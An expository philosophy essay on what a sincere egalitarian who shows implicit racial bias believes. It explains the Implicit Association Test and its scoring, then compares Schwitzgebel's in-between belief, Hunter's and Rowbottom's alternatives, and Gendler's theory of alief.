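# Implicit bias and the nature of belief: in-between belief, alief, structured belief and fragmentation

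## The sincere egalitarian who acts with bias

Implicit bias is a tendency to judge or treat people according to their race, sex, age or other social group without intending to. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied it with tests that do not require people to state their opinions, and many people who reject prejudice show bias on these tests. Such people interest philosophers because we ordinarily work out what people believe from what they say and do. Here, a person's words and actions suggest opposite beliefs, so it is not obvious what the person believes.

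Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), raises the problem with an invented character. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has critically read the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equal intelligence across races compelling. She has often argued for it, coherently and with some heat. Yet when she looks out over a new class, the students who seem brighter to her are never black. An excellent essay from a black student surprises her more than the same essay from a white or Asian student would, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. The bias affects how she grades and how she guides discussion. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent, and she expects less wit from a black cashier.

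Juliet's statement that the races are equally intelligent is an avowal: a sincere statement, aloud or to oneself, that something is so. The familiar descriptions of people whose words and conduct diverge do not fit her. She is not lying, since she tells herself in private exactly what she tells her opponents in debate, and openly racist remarks shock her. (Some philosophers, John Searle among them, hold that nobody can sincerely assert a thing without believing it. That definition would settle Juliet's case before anyone had argued about it, so Schwitzgebel leaves "sincere" with its everyday meaning.)

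Juliet does not have to be deceiving herself either. A self-deceived person hides an unwelcome fact from herself, whereas Juliet, as Schwitzgebel describes her, could know all of this about herself and want to change. Sometimes she deliberately reads black students' comments generously, but she cannot keep that up all day, and the generosity sometimes turns into condescension, which reflects the same low expectation.

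So we can't explain Juliet's case by saying she is unaware of her bias either. Real people seem to have some of this self-knowledge too. Ratliff and Smith (2024) report in *The Implicit Association Test* that people can predict their own scores on a test of implicit bias at least to some extent. Even if Juliet had never noticed her surprise at good essays, she would be missing a fact about her reactions, and we would still have to ask what she believes about race.

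Simple uncertainty does not explain Juliet's behavior. Many philosophers measure belief as confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, but no single number describes her. If her confidence in equality were only 0.6, she would hedge in both the debate and the classroom. Instead, she does not hedge in debate, and her reactions in the classroom steadily lean the other way. Letting the number vary with her surroundings helps little, because she can show both her egalitarian view and her bias in the same minute. Schwitzgebel imagines her grading a black student's essay on the intellectual equality of the races. She agrees with its conclusion but marks it too low.

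### Measuring an attitude without asking about it

Juliet is fictional, but much of the evidence that real people resemble her comes from psychology, which distinguishes explicit from implicit attitudes. An explicit attitude is one that researchers measure by asking the person directly, for instance with a questionnaire. An indirect measure is a test that lets researchers infer an attitude from performance, such as speed or errors, without asking about it. An implicit attitude is whatever state produces the responses on indirect measures.

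That last definition leaves open whether the state is a belief and whether it is unconscious. In 1995, by contrast, Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people cannot correctly identify by introspection, and many readers came to treat "implicit bias" and "unconscious bias" as synonyms. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, now recommend that "implicit" mean only "indirectly measured", because researchers can easily agree on whether a test measures something directly, but much less easily on which mental processes it measures.

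Psychologists also distinguish attitudes in a narrow sense, which link a group to good or bad, from stereotypes, which link it to a trait such as cleverness. Juliet's bias is mostly a stereotype, but the term "implicit attitude" can cover both when the question is what she believes.

The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. It relies on the idea that people sort things faster when the things that share a response key already go together in their minds. In the race version, faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the test-taker presses a left or a right key as fast as she can. There are seven blocks of trials:

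1. Faces only (20 trials): left for white, right for black.
2. Words only (20 trials): left for pleasant, right for unpleasant.
3. Faces and words in alternation (20 trials): left for a white face or a pleasant word, right for a black face or an unpleasant word.
4. The same again (40 trials).
5. Faces only, with the sides swapped (30 trials): left for black, right for white.
6. Faces and words in alternation (20 trials): left for a black face or a pleasant word, right for a white face or an unpleasant word.
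7. The same again (40 trials).

Researchers usually give half of the test-takers the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice favours neither pairing. In the preferred version, the clock runs until the test-taker hits the correct key, so a mistake adds to her recorded time. No one asks her what she thinks of black or white people.

Only the blocks that mix faces and words count towards the score. In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) developed the scoring method that is now standard, and its result is called the D score. The invented times below show how it works, with four trials per block instead of 20 or 40.

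| Block | Left key | Times (milliseconds) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | white or pleasant | 600, 700, 900, 1000 | 800 |
| 6 | black or pleasant | 700, 800, 1000, 1100 | 900 |
| 4 | white or pleasant | 550, 650, 750, 850 | 700 |
| 7 | black or pleasant | 600, 700, 850, 950 | 775 |

The scorer compares Block 6 with Block 3, and Block 7 with Block 4. This test-taker was on average 100 milliseconds slower in Block 6 than in Block 3. The scorer divides that difference by about 177 milliseconds, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all eight times in the two blocks, and gets 0.56. For Blocks 7 and 4, the difference is 75 milliseconds and the standard deviation about 138, which gives 0.54. The D score is the average of the two results, 0.55. By convention, a positive score means she was faster when white faces shared a key with pleasant words. A guide for test-takers, *How to take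 the Implicit Associations Test*, would class her score as a "moderate" association.

Dividing by the spread corrects for overall speed, because people who respond slowly overall tend to show larger differences in milliseconds, whatever their attitudes. Someone who took twice as long on every trial in the table would have twice the difference and twice the spread, so her score would still be 0.55.

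By late 2023, visitors to the website of Project Implicit, a nonprofit that offers the test to the public, had completed more than forty million IATs. Ratliff and Smith report that about 67 percent of those who took the race test scored in the pro-white direction, including 73 percent of white participants and 41 percent of black participants. The visitors chose to take the test, so these figures don't represent any country's population. Visitors also lean pro-white when asked directly, but much more weakly.

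Answers and scores are somewhat related, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives typical correlations between direct and indirect measures of about 0.20 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation varies widely by subject. Under the older scoring method, Greenwald and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 for preferences between George Bush and Al Gore, 0.29 for race and 0.11 for age.

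A pro-white score does not make someone a Juliet. Schwitzgebel expects she would get one, but he doubts that such a score alone would justify calling a person racist in the way she is. Her bias shows in her feelings, predictions and decisions about particular people over years, whereas the test records keyboard response times of fractions of a second, and one person's score can change from one sitting to the next. Project Implicit also tells visitors, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that the IAT cannot show whether a person is prejudiced, if "prejudiced" describes people who report negative attitudes towards a group. Juliet is fictional, but the test provides evidence that a gap between people's answers and their automatic responses is common.

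### Two theories of what it is to believe

What Juliet believes depends partly on what believing is, and the philosophers who disagree about her mostly start from one of two theories.

According to representationalism, to believe something is to store a mental representation of it that plays a certain role. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel, who rejects the theory but thinks it is probably the dominant one, illustrates it with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Your mind stores a representation with that content. When you want a beer, you retrieve it, combine it with your desire and walk to the kitchen. When someone asks whether there is any beer, you retrieve the same representation and say yes. Philosophers sometimes say that such a representation is in the "belief box", a metaphor for its role. Early stages of vision also involve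 representations, but we do not believe those, because a representation counts as a belief only if it is available for reasoning and for deciding what to do.

Dispositionalists define belief by a person's pattern of tendencies and leave open what mechanism produces them. They usually trace their view to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described what it is to believe that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The believer tells herself and others that it is thin, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders and pictures accidents. A belief's dispositional profile is the set of tendencies to act, feel, infer and speak that is typical of someone who holds it. A believer need not show every tendency on every occasion. A skater who would enjoy watching the others fall in will not warn them, but he still believes that the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel points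 out that such excuses must have a limit, or we could credit anyone with any belief and explain away all the evidence against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist can still say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, because he consistently behaves and reacts like someone who believes it. A representationalist would count this behavior as strong evidence of the belief, but would say that whether he has it depends on what is going on inside him.

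Dispositionalism and representationalism usually have the same implications about what a person believes, since someone who has stored the right representation will usually have the right tendencies, but they can differ in Juliet's case. On the dispositionalist theory, a person can match a profile to a greater or lesser degree, just as she can be more or less extraverted, but she cannot closely match the profiles of an egalitarian and a racist at once. Representationalists find it more natural to treat belief as yes or no, because the mind either has stored the representation or has not. They can also accept in principle that a mind has stored both a claim and its denial.

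### Associations and propositions

The dispute also depends on how the mind stores the bias. On a common view, an implicit bias is an association, a quick and automatic step from "elderly", for example, to "frail" or "forgetful". Gabbrielle Johnson explains this view in *The Psychology Of Bias* with the pair "salt" and "pepper". Most people who hear "salt" think "pepper", because the link between them has an associative structure, in which one idea activates another. The link is not a claim about salt, so it cannot be true or false, and nobody can refute it.

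Unlike the association between salt and pepper, the thought that salt is cheap has a propositional structure, meaning that it can be true or false and can serve as a premise. "Salt is cheap" and "cheap things are not worth stealing" together imply that salt is not worth stealing, while nothing follows from "salt, pepper". The two should also change in different ways. A look at the price list could change someone's mind about whether salt is cheap, but to weaken the association with pepper she would have to encounter salt many times without pepper, or with something else.

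Juliet's bias could have either structure. Black faces may simply call up ideas of dullness in her, or some part of her mind may contain the claim that black people are less intelligent, and she may unknowingly reason from it when she picks up an essay. Despite its name, the Implicit Association Test does not distinguish between these possibilities, because a stored claim about a group could slow a test-taker down in Blocks 6 and 7 just as a bare association could, and either could produce a score of 0.55.

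Philosophers have given four main accounts of what someone like Juliet believes. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, because she only partly matches the profile of that belief. Tamar Gendler holds that she believes they are, but also has a contrary alief, Gendler's word for an automatic, associative state that typically joins a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Eric Mandelbaum holds that the bias is itself an unconscious belief with a propositional structure. Fragmentationists hold that she has stored the content that the races are equally intelligent in one fragment and the opposite content in another. A fragment is a body of information that she uses in some situations or tasks and not in others.

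## Schwitzgebel: she is in between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel thinks the question "Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent?" has no correct yes-or-no answer. We could know every way in which she tends to act, think and feel and still be unable to say yes or no, just as we can know that a man is five foot eleven and be unable to say whether he is tall. She has an in-between belief, a state that only partly matches the profile of a belief.

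### Why "believes" is a vague word

Schwitzgebel's argument in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) starts from the many tendencies that go with a single belief, which he sorts into three kinds. A person who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to go there when she wants one (behavior), to feel surprised if she finds none (feeling) and to conclude that there is beer in the house (thinking). No single tendency is essential, and none is enough by itself, not even a feeling of inner agreement, which people sometimes have towards sentences they do not really understand. Schwitzgebel compares believing to being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations and cools off slowly, and no further fact makes him hot-tempered.

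A missing tendency does not always count against a belief. The skater who kept quiet about the thin ice believed it was thin, but he wanted to watch the others fall in. Schwitzgebel also describes Joe, who is so stingy with his beer that he won't admit to a thirsty guest that he has any. We excuse Joe because his silence affects little else, and he still goes to the fridge when he is thirsty himself. If he denied having beer and had no reason to lie, we would conclude that he didn't know it was there. Schwitzgebel knows of no exact rule for accepting excuses, but his rough rule is to reject any that would make our generalizations about believers useless.

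Juliet's low expectations of black people are hard to excuse, because they appear in the classroom, on the hiring committee and at the checkout. Schwitzgebel contrasts her with a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground. The man does believe the floor will hold him. His trembling is a narrow departure from the profile, and he does not reason as if the floor were weak, whereas Juliet forms one judgment after another about who is clever.

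If excuses have limits, some people must have part of a belief's profile and have no excuse for lacking the rest. They can match almost all of the profile, almost none of it, or anything in between, and they can depart from it in many respects. Nobody can say exactly where in this range belief begins, so "believes" is vague, as "tall" is.

We already treat other broad tendencies this way. Schwitzgebel's computer is almost always stable, but it tends to be unstable after he runs a print job. If his son wants to play games on it during a flight, he can say it is stable, but he should not say so to a friend who wants to borrow it to print her dissertation. An accurate general description has to specify when the computer is likely to crash. Similarly, if a woman named Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, he would not call her simply honest or dishonest.

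A short answer about Juliet can also be good enough for a particular purpose. To someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. A black student who is advising another about her class could fairly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. A careful description would set out her tendencies on both sides:

| | Fits the belief that the races are equally intelligent | Does not fit it |
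|---|---|---|
| Behavior | She argues for equality, and sometimes makes an effort to read black students' comments generously | Her grading and her handling of class discussion favor other students |
| Thinking | She concludes from the research that the races are equal | She needs more evidence before she judges a black applicant intelligent |
| Feeling | Openly racist remarks shock her | An excellent essay surprises her more when a black student wrote it |

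Both columns contain actions, thoughts and feelings. Schwitzgebel therefore objects to dividing the case, as Gendler does, into a reflective belief and an automatic alief. He thinks the two kinds of response are too mixed together for belief to belong to only one of them.

The table also helps explain why he rejects using a single number for Juliet's degree of belief. Her lack of hesitation in debate counts against a middling number, and no single number can show which parts of a profile someone matches. Juliet's opposite would be a man who argues that the races differ in intelligence but is never surprised by a clever black student and grades everyone fairly. Giving both of them 0.5 would hide how they differ.

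The same thing happens with beliefs that have nothing to do with prejudice. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she talks about a male anarchist. She is quite sure of the rule when someone states it but ignores it when she speaks, so it would be wrong to describe her as, say, 60 percent sure of it.

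### Do other theories of belief have to agree?

Schwitzgebel thinks that philosophers who reject his dispositionalism should still accept in-between beliefs. Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes, and a state can play only part of that role. Interpretationists hold that a person believes something if crediting her with that belief helps us make sense of patterns in her behavior, and her behavior can fit those patterns more or less well.

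His case is weaker against representationalists, who find it natural to treat belief as yes or no. Schwitzgebel blames the image of a "belief box". He replies that, to count as a belief, a stored representation must also be connected to reasoning and action in the right way, and that it may have only some of those connections. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, agree that something comes in degrees, but they say it is access to the belief. On their view, a person has a stored belief whether she retrieves it easily or with difficulty, and in many situations or few. A representationalist can therefore accept everything in the table above and still deny that Juliet's belief is in between.

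### Hunter: she believes only what her bias suggests

In a 2009 manuscript, David Hunter defends what Schwitzgebel calls the anti-judgment view. This view implies that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent and does not believe that the races are equal. Her avowals would show only that she is alienated from her belief. Hunter thinks that people can have a belief that they themselves judge to be false or unjustified, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't.

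If he had to credit Juliet with one belief or the other, Schwitzgebel would choose the racist one, because it better fits how she treats her students and co-workers every day. He notes that nobody says "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief of mine is false", but he gives this little weight because his own view also leads to some awkward sentences.

His main objection is that Hunter leaves out too much of what believing involves. How Juliet weighs the evidence, which side she takes in an argument and how she reasons when she stops to think are all part of her attitude to race, and they sometimes affect what she does. Hunter's own definition seems to require them. Hunter holds that a person believes something if she tends to behave and respond in whatever ways would serve her plans and goals if it were true. One of Juliet's goals is presumably to accept truths and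 avoid falsehoods. If black people really were less intelligent, she would be failing at that goal every time she argued for equality, so she does not fully meet Hunter's condition for the racist belief. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone who rejects her own belief as false already lacks part of its profile, which makes alienation one way of being in between believing and not believing.

That seems right if belief has as broad a profile as both philosophers suppose. The disagreement is also narrower than one would expect from the labels, because Hunter allows that it may sometimes be appropriate to describe someone as in between believing and not believing.

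### Rowbottom: her confidence shifts

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) proposed that the people Schwitzgebel describes may simply have a degree of confidence that varies greatly with context. Juliet would be confident of equality in a debate and much less confident in front of a new class.

Besides raising the case in which she agrees with a black student's essay on equality but marks it too low, Schwitzgebel objects that we need to be able to describe her general attitude. Suppose she is mowing the lawn and thinking about nothing in particular. People do not stop believing things when they think about something else, so she must still have some attitude to racial equality. If all we know is that she believes one thing in debates and another in class, we cannot say what that attitude is.

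In a later paper, *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom answers both objections. He points out that her confidence might change only when something triggers a change, such as meeting or imagining someone who is not white, rather than every time her surroundings change. When no trigger is present, her confidence would be the same whether she was mowing the lawn, washing the dishes or sleeping.

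He then describes two ways in which a shift could happen. The first depends on information. Write D(p | b) for a person's confidence in p when her background information is b. Schwitzgebel's paper includes a soldier, Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad, but who trembles on the battlefield. Let p be "death is bad" and r be "my death is imminent", and suppose that for Kaipeng:

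- D(p | r) = 0.9
- D(p | not r) = 0.1

In the barracks, Kaipeng has no reason to accept r, so the second number applies, and he sincerely says that death is not bad. On the battlefield he accepts r, so the first number applies, and he trembles. His new information changes which number applies, but not the numbers themselves. For Juliet, the new information might be that she is looking at a black student. The shift might well be irrational, since a student's color is no evidence about whether the races are equally intelligent, but Rowbottom is explaining what people do and allows for irrational shifts.

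Moods can also change how confident a person is. When a child is born, Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, is sure that God exists. When the church gossips have invaded his house, he finds the idea foolish. His information about God may be the same on both occasions. Rowbottom suggests that Antonio's confidence is high when he feels wonder, lower when he is calm and lowest when he is irritated. He also suggests that when we ask what Antonio believes in general, we usually mean what he believes when calm.

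This explains the lawn example. The underrated essay is harder to explain, and Rowbottom offers two possibilities. First, people can be wrong about how confident they are, so Juliet may seem to herself to be sure of equality while her real confidence is low. But then her confidence stays low as she grades the essay, which is close to Hunter's view of her. Second, her confidence may rise and fall too fast for anyone to notice. Rowbottom admits that this would be extremely hard to distinguish from a stable but odd set of tendencies.

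Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in Juliet's case, not that it is probable, and he finds it most plausible where a person's information or emotions change a great deal. His view is also closer to Schwitzgebel's than it first appears. He says that D(p | b) can be understood as the confidence a person is disposed to have in p when her information is b. A complete list of these values for Juliet would show when she is confident of equality and when she isn't, which is much of what Schwitzgebel wants in place of a yes-or-no answer about whether she believes in it.

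Schwitzgebel also considers saying that Juliet believes both things at once. He thinks this is confusing unless we specify in which respects she believes each, and specifying that already gives the in-between answer.

### A too comfortable view of oneself

Schwitzgebel thinks the facts about Juliet leave open how to use the word "believe". Philosophers could agree on everything in the table and still decide that an avowal is enough for belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) calls this view intellectualism and argues that it is a bad choice on practical grounds. When more than one way of classifying a case fits the facts, he says, we should choose the one that best serves our interests and values.

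His example is Daniel, a thirty-year-old graduate student who insists that low-wage workers deserve at least as much respect as the well paid. Daniel argues about it with his right-leaning uncle and makes a point of tipping generously. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, and he has to work at being respectful to a waiter. When he tells a man who clears tables in a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. Daniel would hardly notice if a well-dressed customer interrupted a poorly dressed one in a shop, but he would find the reverse rude.

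Schwitzgebel argues that because "belief" is one of the central terms in philosophy, it should stand for the most important thing it could reasonably stand for. He thinks how Daniel generally lives and reacts matters more than what Daniel would say on reflection. Schwitzgebel suggests the word "judgment" for the reflective side, so Daniel judges that the working poor deserve equal respect but does not fully believe it.

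The choice of word also affects how people examine themselves. If avowals were enough, Daniel could find out what he believes just by asking himself whether the working poor deserve respect. He would answer yes and think well of himself. On Schwitzgebel's account, he would also have to consider whom he listens to and whom he steps aside for in a corridor. Schwitzgebel worries that intellectualism encourages "noxiously comfortable" views of ourselves, and he includes himself. He says being a good father matters far more to him than writing a few more essays, but he leaves for work early, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on family vacations. When his wife asks whether he really believes family is more important, his best answer is "kind of".

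Gendler, Karen Jones and Aaron Zimmerman have all suggested to Schwitzgebel that this could backfire. Daniel might become defensive if someone questioned his beliefs, and might listen more willingly if told that of course he believes in equal respect, but that some of his reactions don't fit that belief. Schwitzgebel calls this an open empirical question. Some studies suggest that it helps to credit people with virtues they don't fully have, while others suggest that frank confrontation works better. He adds that Daniel may find it easier to hear that his attitude is mixed than that he doesn't believe what he says.

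The philosopher Jack Marley-Payne asks why the discussion should center on the biased person's feelings. In a reply to Schwitzgebel that accompanies his paper *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, he suggests that black Americans might be better able to mobilize against structural racism if they described biased people as having discriminatory beliefs. He presents this as debatable. It would support calling the bias a belief outright at least as much as calling Juliet's state in between.

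So the practical argument depends on guesses about how people respond to different descriptions of themselves, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that it will not persuade people with different priorities. It does show that intellectualists need a reason for treating Juliet's avowal as the part of her attitude that counts, but it gives us no new information about her mind.

### Sincerity without full belief

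If Schwitzgebel is right, Juliet sincerely asserts something she does not fully believe. This is impossible on Searle's definition of sincerity, so Schwitzgebel needs a different one, and he sketches two. According to the first, a sincere speaker must judge that what she says is true, but need not believe it in the fuller sense. Juliet meets this condition, because she reaches the same verdict whenever she considers the question. According to the second, sincerity requires fewer dispositions than belief does. Schwitzgebel doesn't say which ones, but they might include saying the same thing in private and being ready to defend it.

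Schwitzgebel's view has more trouble accommodating ordinary conversation. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, he will say yes, and "kind of" would mislead the listener into thinking that he had doubts about the question. But his grandmother can also ask whether he really believes it, since he doesn't act that way. Schwitzgebel explains that we talk about belief both to report what a person would say and to predict and explain what the person does. For most beliefs, one answer serves both purposes. If I believe that class starts at two, I will say so and turn up at two. For Daniel, the answers differ, and Schwitzgebel would treat his "I believe" as a report of his judgment. He accepts this as a drawback of his proposal. So Daniel can be entirely sincere when he says what he believes and still be partly wrong about it.

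Avowing a belief can also commit a person to living by it, an idea Schwitzgebel takes from other philosophers. Often living by it takes no effort. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department, he starts taking his forms to John almost at once. Judgments about race, marriage or religion change a person's habits much more slowly, and Juliet has not finished changing hers in the way her avowal commits her to.

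### Does a profile explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a dispositional profile describes what a person does without explaining it. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Likewise, Juliet's tendency to undervalue black students' essays cannot by itself lower a grade; some event in her mind has to lower it.

A dispositionalist could reply that the cause is whatever underlies the tendency. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask what that is. They think it hopeless to match each belief with a particular kind of brain state, and the obvious psychological candidate is a mental representation. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see little left of dispositionalism if representations do all the causing. Dispositionalists also can't easily say that beliefs cause nothing, because Schwitzgebel himself counts drawing conclusions among a believer's tendencies. When someone infers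 that it will be cold from her beliefs that it is snowing and that it is cold when it snows, those two beliefs seem to cause the new one.

A card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues published in 1956 illustrates the complaint. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that the second group has to represent the task using negations, which take longer to process. A dispositionalist can say that people with the second group's belief about the task are disposed to sort slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

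Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point about Geraldine, a mother in one of Schwitzgebel's examples. She sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, though she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She also criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs, which Schwitzgebel includes as a natural detail. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Geraldine has two conflicting beliefs about her son and relieves the resulting discomfort by being hard on her friend. Whether or not they are right about her, they offer a reason for her behavior that is missing from Schwitzgebel's description.

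The best reply is that something in the mind must produce these tendencies, but it doesn't have to be called "belief". We explain people's behavior by their character traits without knowing what produces those traits. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that knowing someone is conscientious helps us understand why she has no credit card debt and lets us predict that she won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. Describing Juliet's beliefs could be informative in the same way, because it connects her surprise at one essay with her behavior on the hiring committee. In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel says his account should supplement representational theories in cognitive science, not replace them.

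Schwitzgebel has since become more critical of those theories. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* argues that they commit us to too much detail about how the mind works. When a woman gets up to fetch a beer, for example, a representationalist should be able to say which representation moved her. It might be that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles left. A dispositionalist does not have to choose among these. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he called it premature to tie belief to any one picture of the mind's structure while cognitive science is so unsettled. He wrote that he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have whenever they believe that their daughter is at school.

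The reply successfully defends how he uses the word, but it leaves him little to say about where Juliet's low expectations come from. Either an association or a stored claim could produce them, and "in between" describes her equally well in both cases. Anyone trying to change her reactions would need to know which one was producing them.

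## Gendler: she believes in equality but has a contrary alief

Gendler argues that Juliet simply believes the races are equally intelligent, and that her low expectations and other biased reactions come from a contrary alief.

Gendler (2008) begins *Alief and Belief* with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it. Yet many are afraid. A newspaper reporter watched one woman grip the glass wall with one hand and a guard's arm with the other.

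Gendler doesn't think these visitors still doubt that the glass is safe. They are not like someone playing Russian roulette, who knows the risk is real and hopes for the best. Nor have they forgotten that the glass is safe. Gendler once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend. While telling him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the cash away.

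Gendler's explanation is that glass sets off different responses than a wooden porch does. On the porch, what people see agrees with what they believe, and they walk on. On the Skywalk, they seem to see the edge of a cliff, feel afraid and get ready to step back. These responses compete with their intention to walk forward.

The visitor's alief joins a representation (the look of a cliff), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (muscles that prepare for retreat). The three tend to occur together because her own experience, or that of her ancestors, has linked them. Something in her surroundings or thoughts triggers them, whether or not she notices. Gendler chose the name because the state is associative, automatic and arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. She describes the content of the Skywalk alief as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" Strictly,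 a person alieves all three parts together, but Gendler also allows the looser statement that the visitor believes that the glass is safe and alieves that it is dangerous.

The philosopher Andy Egan worried that alief might be three familiar states under one name. Gendler answers that our vocabulary makes us list the parts separately, but that the bundle may be more basic than belief or desire. A baby might start with something like "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink" and only later develop attitudes that require distinguishing how things seem from how they are.

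### The bottle labeled "not sodium cyanide"

The psychologist Paul Rozin spent decades studying similar reactions. His participants hesitated to eat fudge shaped like dog feces, although they knew they had just eaten a piece of the same fudge. In a 1986 study, they watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled "sodium cyanide".

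The participants might have been reluctant because they were imagining that the bottle contained poison. Gendler therefore relies more on a study that Rozin and two colleagues published four years later. An experimenter poured sugar from a commercial package into two empty bottles and told the participant what it was. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". The participant attached the labels, and the experimenter put sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of Kool-Aid. People were again reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though somewhat less so than in the earlier study.

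The participants had just seen someone fill the bottle with sugar, so they are unlikely to have believed it contained cyanide. If the label prompted them to imagine anything, it was that the bottle did *not* contain cyanide. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off the alief despite the "not".

One could reply that people have to imagine a poisoned bottle before they can negate the thought. Gendler asks how that would make anyone hesitate. On this account, either something the participant has stopped imagining still makes her hesitate, or the content she rejects somehow affects whatever controls her movements. Gendler finds alief a more natural explanation, but the experiment does not rule out the others.

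Gendler also argues more generally that alief differs from belief, supposition and imagination. To believe, suppose or imagine something is to accept it, or regard it as true in some way, if only within a story. Alief requires no acceptance, because one idea can activate another whatever we think of either. For the same reason, two phrases can trigger different aliefs even when we recognize that they are synonyms. Someone can know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to exactly the same substances, and have this clearly in mind, yet recoil only from the first phrase. But according to Gendler, if I know that two sentences mean the same and am thinking about that fact, then in imagining one I also imagine the other.

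Alief also differs from belief and imagination in how it relates to evidence. I revise a belief if I learn that it is false, but I have nothing to revise if I learn that something I am imagining is false. An alief may well survive such a discovery, but then something is wrong with me, because my reactions do not fit what I believe. I can stop imagining something just by deciding to, but I cannot remove an alief that way. I have to build up new associations or learn to suppress the old response.

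### The priming studies

Gendler thinks alief guides much more of our behavior than these odd cases suggest. Her evidence is "priming" studies, in which psychologists expose people to an idea without drawing attention to it and then watch what they do. John Bargh and colleagues had participants make sentences from scrambled words and then fetch the experimenter, who was busy talking to someone. Most of those given words such as "bother" and "intrude" interrupted within ten minutes, compared with fewer than half of those given neutral words and almost none of those given words such as "respect" and "patiently". In another study, people who had made sentences from words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked more slowly to the elevator. Lawrence Williams and Bargh had people plot two points on a graph. Those whose points were far apart later reported weaker attachments to their families and guessed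 that unhealthy food had fewer calories.

Gendler wrote that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt, but some of the best-known results have not held up. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with infrared sensors and found that people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. The same year, Harold Pashler and colleagues repeated the family and calorie studies and found no effect.

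Gendler's original examples, the Skywalk and Rozin's bottles, do not depend on priming, so she can still use them. But she loses much of her support for the claim that slight, unnoticed cues set off aliefs that steer ordinary behavior. This matters for Juliet because her bias shows in grading and hiring, where the cues are less dramatic than a glass floor.

### From the glass floor to the classroom

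In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) describes an alief more simply as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Fear of a long drop is presumably innate, whereas people learn racial bias. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler 2011) explains how someone can learn such a bias without ever agreeing with it.

In a 1995 study by the psychologists Devine and Elliott, people listed the traits in the cultural stereotype of black Americans. Their answers included "lazy", "athletic" and "low in intelligence". People who rejected the stereotype knew it as well as people who endorsed it. Gendler infers that knowing a stereotype is enough to make someone associate the group with those traits, so meeting a black person will sometimes bring them to mind even for someone who thinks the stereotype is false. She quotes Jesse Jackson,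 the civil rights leader, on how painful it was to hear footsteps behind him, think about robbery, and feel relieved when he saw that the person was white.

Juliet's alief might combine the thought of a weak student, a low expectation, and a readiness to look elsewhere for a clever answer. She would have this alief because she grew up around the stereotype, and it would not be evidence of what she believes.

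Gendler denies that her main examples are in-between beliefs. She contrasts them with what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief. Price describes a man who usually avoids walking under ladders but walks under one without unease when he is about to miss a train. A visitor to the Skywalk cannot set aside her fear like that. Gendler says she could probably cross a glass bridge to rescue her child, but would still shudder despite being completely certain that it would hold.

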